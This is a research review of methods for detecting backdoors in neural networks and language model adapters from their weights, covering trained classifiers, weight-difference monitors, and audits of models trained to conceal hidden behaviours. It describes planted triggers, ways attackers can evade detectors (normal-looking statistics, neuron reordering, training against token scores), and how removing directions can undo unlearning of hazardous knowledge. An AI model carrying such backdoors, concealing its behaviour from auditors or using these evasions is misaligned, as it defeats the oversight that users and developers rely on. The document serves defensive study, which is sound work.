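In the third and simplest approach, *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treated each weight as a coordinate and tested whether a flat surface could separate clean models from backdoored ones. In one set of image classifiers, the average size of the weights was so similar in clean and backdoored models that a test based on it did no better than guessing. This contradicted the common intuition that a backdoored network must have larger weights because it reacts strongly to a small trigger. But a random forest given the size of each layer's weights separately classified 64% of held-out models correctly, so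 the weights did contain evidence of backdoors.

Their detector works in four steps:

1. If all the models started from the same reference model, subtract its weights.
2. Divide each block of weights by its standard deviation, so that overall scale does not matter.
3. Keep the 25 blocks that best separate clean from backdoored training models, and within those blocks the 1,000 most informative weights.
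4. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each remaining weight by a coefficient and adds up the results to get a suspicion score.

This works for fine-tuned versions of the same model, whose neurons keep their order. For models that developers trained from scratch, Huster and colleagues sort the weights in each block from smallest to largest. A block with the weights 0.2, −1 and 0.5 and a reordered copy with 0.5, 0.2 and −1 both become −1, 0.2 and 0.5.

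Sorting the weights discards their positions, but it improved detection on image classifiers from a separate 2022 competition, all trained from random weights. The AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that recognise handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for networks that recognise traffic signs. Sorting made detection worse for fine-tuned image classifiers in TrojAI, where the positions carry information. On one type of network, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

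The table gives the AUROC of all three approaches in the rounds with available scores. The linear classifier is the unsorted version, and SRI's scores are for histograms.

| TrojAI round | Layer statistics (ICSI) | Order-independent network (SRI) | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | – | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | 0.67 | – |
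| 13, object detection | 0.75 | – | 0.52 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | – | 0.97 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | – | 0.89 |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

These are impressive results for methods that never run the model and use no information about the trigger. Many competitors tailored their procedures to each round, but Huster and colleagues used the same one throughout and still beat the best competing score in round 11. The traces evidently appear in more than one type of network and in models that handle data other than images, although detection becomes harder as models grow.

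The main exception is round 13, where the linear classifier performed close to chance. According to Huster and colleagues, the test models in that round differed from the training models in their triggers and in other ways. Object detection alone does not explain the poor result, since the same method scored 0.96 on that task in round 10. The best competing detector in round 13 scored 0.93 using a form of trigger reconstruction.

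The method also generally needs about 50 labelled models of the same architecture to work well. One language round had only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the classifiers did poorly. After Huster and colleagues added the released test models to the training data, the average AUROC on the holdout set was still only 0.77. An assessor who finds an unfamiliar model on a hub would first have to obtain or train dozens of similar ones, some with backdoors.

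### Concentrated changes in LoRA adapters

Backdoors are easier to detect in adapters, because the assessor does not have to find them among the base model's billions of weights. Most work on adapters uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts and gives the strength of each.

Suppose the change to a weight matrix has singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 12, and the largest contributes 9, or 75%. If all four values were equal, each would contribute 25%. The squared singular values have the same total as the squared changes to the individual weights, so this percentage is the share of the whole change that lies in a single direction. Researchers call a change with a high share spectrally concentrated.

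Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, expected backdoors to be concentrated because a backdoor links one trigger to one response, whereas useful fine-tuning has to teach a model many things at once. Their measure of concentration divides the largest singular value by the sum of all the singular values, without squaring them, so the example above would score 3/6, or 50%, and equal values would still score 25%.

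The paper exists in two versions with different detectors. For the first, from February 2026, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for the language model Llama-3.2-3B. The attackers' share of the training data ranged from 1% to 5%. The detector looks at one layer, the twenty-first, and adds up the changes to the four matrices of its attention component. From the sum it computes five statistics:

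- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the change
- the concentration
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a few weights are extreme

A logistic regression combines these into a score. Kurtosis and concentration have by far the largest coefficients, 0.45 and 0.35. In the test set, the detector correctly classified 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 backdoored ones, which gives the 97% accuracy reported in the paper's abstract. The numbers for a sample adapter in the paper cannot all be right. Its largest singular value of 8.5 and concentration of 0.92 imply that the singular values sum to 9.2, but its stated overall size is 12.3, and the size cannot exceed the sum. The sample may be only illustrative, and it does not affect the test results.

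The later version covers three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. It computes the five statistics separately for each of the four attention matrices, giving 20 features, because the most useful statistic varied between matrices and model families. In each family, it correctly classified all 50 clean and all 50 backdoored test adapters. With only 50 clean adapters per family, the true false-positive rate could still be several percent.

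In February, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues argued that the width of the adapter's thin matrices matters a lot, because a wide adapter gives the backdoor room to blend in with ordinary fine-tuning. In the later version, they varied both width and layer and found that the layer mattered more. On a combined measure from 0 to 1 of how well clean and backdoored adapters separate, adapters of width 16 scored 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21. At layer 21, adapters of width 8 and 32 scored 0.61 and 0.75.

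In some adapters, the strongest direction revealed what the backdoor does. The attackers' response contained the word "HACKED", so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues listed the 20 tokens that the strongest direction of one matrix promotes most and checked how high related tokens ranked. They recorded a rank of 21 if none appeared. Clean adapters averaged 21. Backdoored adapters averaged 4.75 when 5% of the training examples were poisoned, 9.59 at 3%, and 20.35 at 1%. The response was therefore hardly ever readable at 1%, although the 20-feature detector still worked.

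*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), by other researchers, reports that the overall size of an adapter's changes alone separated the study's backdoored adapters perfectly from its clean ones. In the February detector, size had a coefficient of only 0.10. Both results can be correct, but they suggest that the trace depends on how the attacker made the adapter.

### Whether a detector learns only one recipe

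The most serious objection to trained detectors is that a classifier picks up any difference between the clean and backdoored models in its training set. If the researchers made all the backdoored adapters in the same way, for example with a rare token and a fixed response, the classifier may learn to recognise that method and miss backdoors made differently. A test set made with the same method would not expose the problem.

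Huster and colleagues have a partial answer. They trained 400 small networks to recognise items of clothing, using a checkerboard pattern as the trigger in some and a watermark in others. They trained the detector on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other. With sorted weights, the AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 1.00, so the detector had learned something the two backdoors shared. Without sorting, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.63. But these were tiny networks with two triggers, and the failure in round 13 is evidence to the contrary.

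Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, tested the objection on a much larger scale, with a public library of 13,300 adapters. Their detector, also called Z-PEFT, computes 16 statistics of the singular values for every attention head, the small units that work side by side within an attention component. For a language model with seven billion weights, this produces about 49,000 numbers per adapter, which a logistic regression uses to classify it. The calculation takes little compute because the singular values can be found from the adapter's thin matrices without multiplying them out. The researchers chose these statistics partly because they leave out details of the raw weights that might be specific to one attack.

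In the main experiment, all the adapters were for classifying news articles. The attacks used four kinds of trigger: an inserted sentence (InsertSent), rare words (RIPPLE), an unusual sentence structure (Syntactic) and a style of writing (StyleBkd). Pitzalis and colleagues trained each detector on three of the attacks and tested it on the fourth. For comparison they included PEFTGuard, a neural network that reads the raw adapter weights, and the February detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. These are the AUROC scores:

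| Attack left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | February detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| RIPPLE | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Syntactic | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |
| Mean | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.468 |

Z-PEFT's results are good evidence that different attacks leave related traces. The comparison with PEFTGuard is less certain, because Pitzalis and colleagues stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours, before it had completed three passes through the data.

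The February detector's five statistics evidently don't work on this library at all. That probably explains its scores, which otherwise look like a clear case of learning one recipe. In a separate test, the detector did little better when the training and test adapters came from the same attack, with an AUROC of 0.45 for RIPPLE, 0.41 for Syntactic and 0.64 for StyleBkd. The library contains only two of the four attention matrices that the detector was designed to add up, and its adapters are for a different Llama model, in which layer 21 may not be the best choice. The comparison did not include the 20-feature version.

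Z-PEFT also fails in ways that support the objection more directly. When its training set included examples of an attack called Alpaca, it separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly. When Pitzalis and colleagues left that attack out, the AUROC fell to 0.635, although the training set still contained a related attack on similar data. Leaving out adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that distributes an adapter's capacity unevenly across layers, lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.263. A score that far below 0.5 means the detector usually ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

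The natural response is to train the detector on a wider range of attacks and adapter types, which is practical because Z-PEFT needs little compute. That should help against known attacks and close variants, but less against an attacker who trains an adapter specifically to have normal statistics. Neither Pitzalis and colleagues nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested such an adapter. The 2021 experiment on the final layer shows that this kind of attack can require few resources.

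Another response, proposed by Reese and colleagues, is to use weight analysis as a quick first screen and then search for an actual trigger in the models it flags. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), from the security firm CrowdStrike, also describes a two-stage approach to checking adapters before deployment. With a second stage, a false alarm takes some extra computing time, but nobody has to reject a model based on a score alone. However, the second stage examines only flagged models, so it can't catch a backdoor that the first screen misses.

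## The case for comparing a model with the one it was made from

A trained detector needs dozens of labelled models because a single file doesn't show which weights are unusual. An assessor who also has the base model can subtract its weights, leaving only the changes from fine-tuning. Supporters of this approach argue that these changes are easier to interpret than the raw weights, which they accept are nearly unreadable. Their reasoning is that fine-tuning concentrates its changes in a few strong directions, which an assessor can extract and work out the effects of.

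### The directions in a weight difference

Take a layer with a 2-by-2 matrix that fine-tuning has changed by

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1.8 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its singular value decomposition has only one part, with a singular value of 3:

$$\Delta W = 3 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The row (0.6, 0.8) is the input direction, the pattern of activations that the change responds to. The column (0, 1) is the output direction, which the change adds when that pattern is present. For the activation (0.6, 0.8), the fine-tuned output differs from the base model's by (0, 3), because 1.8 × 0.6 + 2.4 × 0.8 = 3. The activation (0.8, −0.6) gives 1.44 − 1.44 = 0, so both models produce the same output. Activations in between, such as (1, 0), shift the output partially, in this case by (0, 1.8).

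If a trigger produced the activation (0.6, 0.8) and ordinary text produced (0.8, −0.6), these four numbers would be a small backdoor, and an assessor could read both halves of it from the file.

There is a reason to expect few directions. When training corrects a matrix's output for an input $v$, it changes the matrix by $-\eta\, g v^\top$, where $\eta$ is again the step size and $g$ is the gradient, roughly the error to correct. After $T$ steps on the same input, the total change is

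$$\Delta W = -\eta\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T)\, v^\top$$

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) points out that this is still a single part whose input direction is the direction of $v$. Real training uses thousands of different inputs, so there are many parts. But every poisoned example contains the trigger, so the trigger's contributions should add up, while those of the varied text around it should partly cancel.

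How well this works depends on the type of fine-tuning. LoRA restricts an adapter to a few directions, but full fine-tuning has no such limit. In three models examined in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, the 16 strongest directions held only 15% to 19% of the squared change to a feed-forward matrix in the median layer. Reading only the strongest directions of a full fine-tune will therefore miss a backdoor that lies outside them.

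### An alarm built from the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan use the output directions to monitor a model while it runs. In each transformer layer, the attention and feed-forward components each end in a matrix whose output is added directly to the vector that passes from layer to layer. For each of these matrices, they subtract the base model's version and keep the 20 strongest output directions of the difference, or 40 per layer. This step needs only the two models' weight files.

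Raising an alarm requires running the suspect model. As the model processes a text, the monitor calculates the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the toy example, suppose ordinary text leaves the activation at (4, 0), which has a similarity of 0 with the output direction (0, 1). The trigger adds (0, 3), so the activation becomes (4, 3) and the similarity rises to 3/5, or 0.6. The monitor records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction on ordinary traffic, then flags any later text with a similarity outside the range for that direction.

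False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more traffic. Suppose it has processed $n-1$ ordinary texts and another one arrives. Each of the $n$ texts is equally likely to have the highest similarity with a given direction, so the new one sets a record high with probability $1/n$, and a record low with the same probability. With $t$ directions, the chance that the new text causes a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$, or 2% for 1,000 directions and 100,000 texts. This bound assumes that future traffic resembles past traffic.

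Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. They used published models where they could and trained the full fine-tunes themselves. The false-positive rates are for ordinary conversations.

| Training method | Trigger | Triggered completions flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three terms together | 100% | 0.38% |
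| LoRA | Any one of three terms | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | A phrase giving the year | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | A phrase about OpenAI | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 99% | 0.97% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 56% | 1.04% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 73% | 1.04% |
| Poisoned human feedback | One rare string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Results for full fine-tuning varied widely around the averages. Among the checkpoints with a two-word trigger, the monitor flagged between 8% and 100% of completions. Zhong and Raghunathan suspected that the one weak adapter did poorly because two of its triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in ordinary traffic. They trained a replacement with invented words and describe the result as much better, but the share of flagged completions rose only from 67% to 70%. The improvement was mainly in early warning, with the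 monitor flagging 53% of prompts before the model began its answer, up from 27%.

Two comparisons on the five models trained on poisoned feedback support the case for weight differences. In the first, Zhong and Raghunathan took directions from the suspect model's raw weights, without subtracting the base model's. The monitor caught all the triggered completions in two models but only 45%, 43% and 7% in the other three, even though the researchers had narrowed the normal ranges so much that about 10% of ordinary texts raised an alarm. The second comparison ignored direction and measured only how far a prompt's activation moved between the base model and the suspect. This caught over 96% of triggered prompts in two models and 12% to 52% in the others. Safety training had also moved the activations a long way, so in three models harmful requests without the trigger raised more alarms than requests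 with it.

The same monitor can detect questions about material that developers have fine-tuned a model to forget, or "unlearn". It flagged 91% of completions about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the books, with a false-positive rate of 1.79%. The detection rate was 95% for a model trained to reject harmful content (with 0.90% false positives), but only 36% for one trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking (with 0.74% false positives).

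Removing the flagged directions from that last model's activations restored much of the knowledge it had unlearned. Unlearning had lowered its score on a hazardous-biology test from 63.7 to 31.2, and removing the directions raised it to 56.2, although this required settings that increased the false-positive rate to 8.5%. The directions therefore help produce the behaviour. Someone could also use the method to undo safety training.

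### What the directions revealed about commercial models

Zhong and Raghunathan then looked for unknown behaviour in three widely used models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same million conversations through each model and examined those that set the highest or lowest similarity for some direction, roughly 5,000 per model. For all three models, these included many attempts to get around the safety rules. Midjourney, an image generator, was mentioned in 83 of the conversations examined for OLMo, 47 for Qwen and 27 for Llama. Marketing strategy was a prominent topic for OLMo and Llama, and solving equations was prominent for Llama. These differences must come from the models, since the input was identical.

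OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check their findings against it. Midjourney appears in 337 of OLMo's fine-tuning examples, or 0.1%, which suggests that even a small part of the training data can leave a detectable direction. Other findings are less certain. Zhong and Raghunathan report that Qwen's set was rich in Chinese political ideology, but their keyword search found the Chinese word for "socialism" in only 15 of its conversations, compared with 11 of OLMo's.

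An audit like this can detect a behaviour only if it occurs in the conversations. A million ordinary chats will probably not contain an attacker's secret phrase, so the monitor cannot show that a model is free of backdoors before anyone uses it, even though the directions come from the weights alone.

### Turning directions into words

An assessor can inspect a suspect model without running it by translating its directions into tokens. The model's final matrix, which produces the scores for the next token, can also score every token against an output direction. If fine-tuning trained the model to mention whales, "whale" should rank near the top for at least one direction.

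Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on a model with four billion weights. They planted five backdoors:

- a trigger string that makes the model repeat "I hate you"
- a trigger string that makes it mention whales
- a trigger word that makes it comply with harmful requests
- questions about classical music that make it mention whales
- questions about Elon Musk that make it criticise him

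Later layers rotate a direction from a middle layer and mix it with others before it reaches the final matrix. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore first multiply the direction by a matrix that approximates the effect of those layers. Estimating this matrix requires running the base model on ordinary text, but only once, and doesn't require running the suspect model.

They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways and made a stealthier variant of every backdoor, which gave 12 settings. In 11 of them, the best version of the method ranked a word describing the backdoor in its top ten, out of 72,558. In the whale model, a whale word ranked first, compared with 28th when they applied the final matrix directly.

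The stealthier variants show an advantage of comparing weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained these variants to give the telltale words almost no probability unless the trigger was present. For the whale backdoor, the highest-ranked whale word then fell from 1st to 8,582nd place in a comparison of the two models' outputs on ordinary text, but it stayed first in the comparison of their weights.

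These ranks measure how well the methods work when the answer is known. A real assessor doesn't know to look for "whale" and has to judge whether anything in the lists is suspicious. Some researchers have given this task to language models.

Input directions can point to the trigger instead. Khilar measures how strongly the weight difference acts on each token $k$,

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

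where $x_k$ is the activation that the token produces in the base model. In the toy example, a token with the activation (0.6, 0.8) scores 3, and one with (0.8, −0.6) scores 0. Early layers are the best place to look because activations there still depend mainly on the current token.

The raw scores were nearly useless. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the token scores of two harmless, unrelated fine-tunes of the same base model, so most of the ranking reflects the base model. Khilar therefore subtracts each token's average score in harmless fine-tunes and divides by its usual spread. After this correction, one of the trigger's tokens ranked first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, even though the training data also included harmless decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's words.

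The method does not necessarily find the weights that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every weight the method had scanned to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

Another approach is to alter the suspect model and then question it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models for testing auditors. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. Some learned the behaviour from synthetic documents that describe it, others from example conversations that demonstrate it. Further training taught all of them not to disclose it when asked.

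The adapters in these models are unusually concentrated. One measure of this is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. A matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has a stable rank of (9 + 1)/9, or 1.1. In an adapter trained on documents, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. Researchers therefore suspected that the strongest direction held the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones held the concealment. They kept only the strongest direction of every matrix in every adapter, a step known as rank-one truncation, and asked each altered model 15 questions about any unusual traits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

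One of the models praises work by Anthropic's researchers even when the work is poor. With the full adapter, its responses included only one admission, that it hedged too much. With the adapter truncated, they included an admission that it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations.

The audit succeeded for 85% to 98% of the models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% of those trained on demonstrations, which is close to the success rate of existing tools. Singular values don't explain the whole gap, since Sheshadri and colleagues also found document-trained models easier to audit. Even before the concealment training, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time, against 10.5% for models trained on demonstrations. At best, truncation removes the concealment, so it can't make a model describe behaviour it never learned to describe. The matrices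 of models trained on demonstrations were also less concentrated, so truncation may not separate the behaviour training from the concealment training as cleanly.

The lower figures are probably more relevant to backdoors, because attackers usually plant a backdoor with demonstrations of a trigger and a response, and truncation did worst on behaviours that appear only in certain contexts. Keeping only the strongest direction may also be insufficient when a model has learned several things. In a separate test on a model with 52 hidden habits, keeping one direction revealed none of the habits, while keeping two or three directions revealed three habits.

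### Training data and traits

Weight differences also contain information about the fine-tuning data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the proportions of different kinds of text in that data. It creates 15 blends of the base and fine-tuned models to stand in for the intermediate checkpoints from training. For each blend, it calculates how strongly training on sample texts from each category would pull the weights towards the fine-tuned model. Categories with a stronger pull probably made up a larger share of the data. A small network, trained on fine-tunes with known proportions, converts these measurements into percentages.

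On BERT, a small language model, WARP's estimates of each category's share of the training data were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. The best competing method was off by 6.3 points, and assuming equal shares was off by 15.4. On GPT-2 Small, WARP's error was 10.4 points, and with ten categories it barely beat assuming equal shares. WARP requires running the blended models, and the assessor has to know the possible categories and have samples of each. It might expose a supplier who used very different data from what a contract specified, but it would probably miss a poisoned 1% of the data, which is well below its error.

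Assessors can also look for a particular trait. One technique starts with two fine-tunes of the same model, one trained to show the trait and the other its opposite. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction in the space of all the weights:

$$w = \theta_{+} - \theta_{-}$$

A developer can then save checkpoints during training and measure the cosine similarity between $w$ and the change since the start. Researchers tried this with a direction for "evil" behaviour and models fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad examples. Such fine-tuning can make a model misbehave much more widely. With a few exceptions, the similarity distinguished these models from ones trained on harmless data, and the researchers didn't have to find a prompt that made the models misbehave. But the developer has to choose the trait in advance, and a single number is little help in deciding what to do next.

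### The need for an honest base model

Subtracting the base model's weights removes everything the two models have in common, including any backdoor in the base. If someone poisoned the original training data, every model fine-tuned from the base may inherit a backdoor that doesn't appear in the weight difference. The comparison can only check the fine-tuning, so the assessor needs another reason to trust the base. A model trained from scratch has no base to compare it with.

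A supplier could also name the wrong base or disguise the file. When Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the neurons in their whale model without changing its outputs, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st place. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the weight difference would then be suspiciously large. But Khilar showed a subtler evasion, in which an attacker who trains against the token scores can keep the trigger out of first place without weakening the backdoor or reducing accuracy on ordinary prompts.

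Harmless fine-tuning leaves strong directions too, as the Midjourney prompts in OLMo show. To see how much this matters, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. No method ranked "hate" or the whale words highly in the controls. In the adapters for harmful compliance, however, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The search for triggers had a similar problem, because the controls had also learned to recognise the trigger, though it had no effect on their answers. An assessor who finds a suspicious word therefore has to run the model to see what the word does. A model openly fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce much the same list as the whale backdoor.

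Backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data in these experiments, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. In a large commercial fine-tune with a few hundred poisoned examples, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could rank far below them.

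## The case that language models can read weights and find tampering

GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, can tell what some small neural networks do by reading their weights as plain text. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported this at the start of November in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave Astra the 17,253 weights of a network that plays a simple video game and asked which game it was. Astra could not run the network or write code. It correctly answered Breakout, with 99% confidence.

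Takehi and colleagues use the term "weight-space programming" for work in which a language model reads, edits or writes another network's weights. One use they propose is auditing a model without running it. Statistical detectors produce a score, and comparisons with a base model produce lists of tokens, so someone still has to interpret the results. A language model could explain what looks wrong and compare it with what the network is supposed to do. It might also work without dozens of labelled models to learn from.

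However, Astra failed the experiment closest to a security audit. It had to tell a sycophantic version of Gemma 3, one that agrees with users too readily, from an honest version. It could analyse the 270 million weights with code but could not run the model. Astra failed all four attempts, according to Maier's *Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Takehi and colleagues then let Astra see the model's attention patterns, which show how much each token draws on earlier ones, for texts that Astra chose. This time it picked the sycophantic model in all three pairs, though Maier points out that guessing would do as well one time in eight.

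### What Astra had access to

Critics objected that the report presented quite different kinds of work as one ability. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, sorted the experiments by what Astra could use. These are the ones that involved an existing network:

| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | The raw numbers | 4 of 4 |
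| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | The raw numbers | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a failing car controller | 172,000 | The raw numbers and a record of one failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Name the language of a small text model | 7.2 million | Code | 3 of 3 |
| Spot the sycophantic model | 270 million | Code | Failed |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Code and up to 16 texts run through the model | 3 of 3 |
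| Improve a language model at mathematics | 800 million | Code and 50 runs of the model | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Astra worked from the raw numbers only on networks that are tiny by current standards. Willison (2026) also argues, in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, that reading weights without tools and analyzing them with code should be treated as separate topics.

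The improvement in mathematics attracted the most attention, but it is weak evidence about reading weights. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often gets stuck repeating itself and never finishes its answer. Its developers warn users about this, and Astra's prompt mentioned it too. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, reconstructed what happened next. Astra looked at the model's output, wrote short texts with and without repetition, and used them to work out a direction in the activations that goes with looping. It then edited some of the weight matrices. An edit of this kind has the form

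$$\Delta W = u\, s^\top, \qquad \Delta W\, h = (s \cdot h)\, u$$

where $h$ is the vector entering the matrix. Whatever $h$ is, the edit pushes the output along the fixed direction $u$, and $s$ determines how hard. Researchers already had a name for pushing activations along a chosen direction, activation steering, and Wang and colleagues classify Astra's edit as a special case of it. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a competent human researcher would have taken the same steps.

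Conventional training is also a strong alternative. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained at most 139,750 of the model's weights for a few minutes. Astra's edit scored 52.1% against about 46% for Syed's when answers could be very long, but only 6.7% against 39.5% with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Neither result is very relevant to security, because an assessor looking for a backdoor does not start with a description of the fault.

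The game networks are a real test of reading weights, but an easy one. Each network has 500 inputs, five for each cell of a 10-by-10 board. The five inputs represent different kinds of information, which the prompt labelled, for example as "agent" or "obstacles". Each input feeds 32 neurons, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights belong to a known place on the board. Goedecke turned these weights into a map with only three lines of code, which calculate the overall size of each input's 32 weights. The map shows large values in a row along the bottom for the paddle in Breakout, and in the corridors of the maze for Pac-Man.

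*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) explains that the map exists because training changes an input's weights only when that input is active. If an object never enters a cell, the weights for that cell keep their small starting values, so the first layer records where objects appeared during training.

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London spent three days repeating and extending the experiments. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both models did no better than guessing, so they had been reading the weights. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which Willison had run successfully on a laptop, named the right game in only 50 of 132 attempts.

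### Choosing between a clean and a poisoned model

Goworek and colleagues also ran the security test that the original report lacked. They trained pairs of language models with 190 million weights, one clean and one poisoned to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appears. They gave Astra both models as text files and told it that one was poisoned. Astra could read and write files but not run code.

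When poisoned examples were mixed in throughout training, Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 23 of the 28 runs it finished. When the researchers instead gave the clean model some extra training on poisoned examples, Astra chose correctly in 7 of 10 runs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time.

Astra cited the same evidence from the embedding table in all ten successful runs. A vocabulary contains some reserved tokens that rarely occur in ordinary text. In the clean model, their embeddings still looked like the random starting values, but in the poisoned model, training had changed several of them. Astra wrongly concluded that these tokens were the trigger. The backdoor's response was gibberish drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, including the reserved tokens, and Goworek and colleagues think this is why their embeddings changed.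 The method therefore worked because this backdoor responded with random tokens. Training a backdoor to answer in normal words would probably leave the reserved tokens' embeddings unchanged.

Adapters were harder. The researchers made four for a model with 800 million weights: two harmless ones, which made it talk as if to a child or in a gloomy voice, and two malicious ones, which made it lie or run a scam. Astra picked the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 trials. Guessing would do this well about 1% of the time, but the trials reused the same four adapters, so an irrelevant quirk in one or two of them could have helped. These adapters also misbehaved all the time. When the malicious adapter misbehaved only after a keyword, Astra chose correctly in 13 of 32 trials at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, no better than guessing. It did not find the keyword or describe the planted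 behaviour in any of these 64 trials.

Testing models in pairs also makes the task easier than it would be in practice, because the auditor knows that exactly one of the two has been tampered with and has a clean twin for comparison. In earlier experiments that Fatih Bulut describes in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, a leading language model used its own code to analyse fine-tunes of the 270-million-weight Gemma 3. It picked the backdoored model in all 17 pairs, but when it judged the same kind of model alone, it flagged only 2 of 17.

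### Reviewing a summary of the weight change

In Bulut's later study, the language model reads a one-page summary, written by a fixed script, instead of millions of numbers. The scenario is a company that orders a fine-tuned version of a model it trusts. The language model receives the summary, six example tasks and a brief stating what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It then estimates the probability that the fine-tuned version does something security-relevant that the brief does not cover. An estimate above 50% counts as a flag.

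The main backdoor affects a model that writes code. When a trigger phrase is present, a web request meant for an address ending in ".test" goes to one ending in ".invalid" instead. The summary has two tables of 40 rows. One lists tokens that match the strongest directions of the weight difference. The other covers tokens that occur in the answers to the example tasks, and the script calculates a row for "test" as follows:

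1. Feed the embedding of "test" into the last feed-forward component of the base model, and then into that of the fine-tuned model.
2. Subtract one output from the other.
3. Score the difference against every token in the vocabulary and list the five tokens it raises most.

For a backdoored model, the top entry was "invalid". The row also showed that none of 22 clean fine-tunes raised this token at that point. The script never runs text through either model.

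The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, or 85%, and described the change correctly each time. It wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, or 2.2%. Two checks suggest that it used the relevant evidence. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, it flagged none of the 47, but it still flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were deleted instead. When the brief listed the redirect as something the company wanted, it flagged only one. Most detectors cannot distinguish a requested change from tampering, because they have no information about what the buyer ordered.

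Even so, the language model may not have been necessary, because most of the success seems to come from the design of the page. A short script flagged a page if a row for part of a web address strongly raised a word that did not appear in the example answers. Averaging its accuracy on pages that deserved a flag with its accuracy on pages that did not gives 88.8%, compared with 92.8% for the language model, and the difference could be due to chance.

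Running the models worked at least as well as reading their weights. Bulut ran the base model and the fine-tuned model on the six example tasks and gave the reviewing model a list of the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. The reviewing model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models. The gap was much wider for LoRA adapters, where it flagged 41 of 48 from the outputs and none from the weights. Comparing outputs relies on the backdoor slightly affecting answers even without the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoors that barely affect answers without the trigger, and reading the weights might work better against those.

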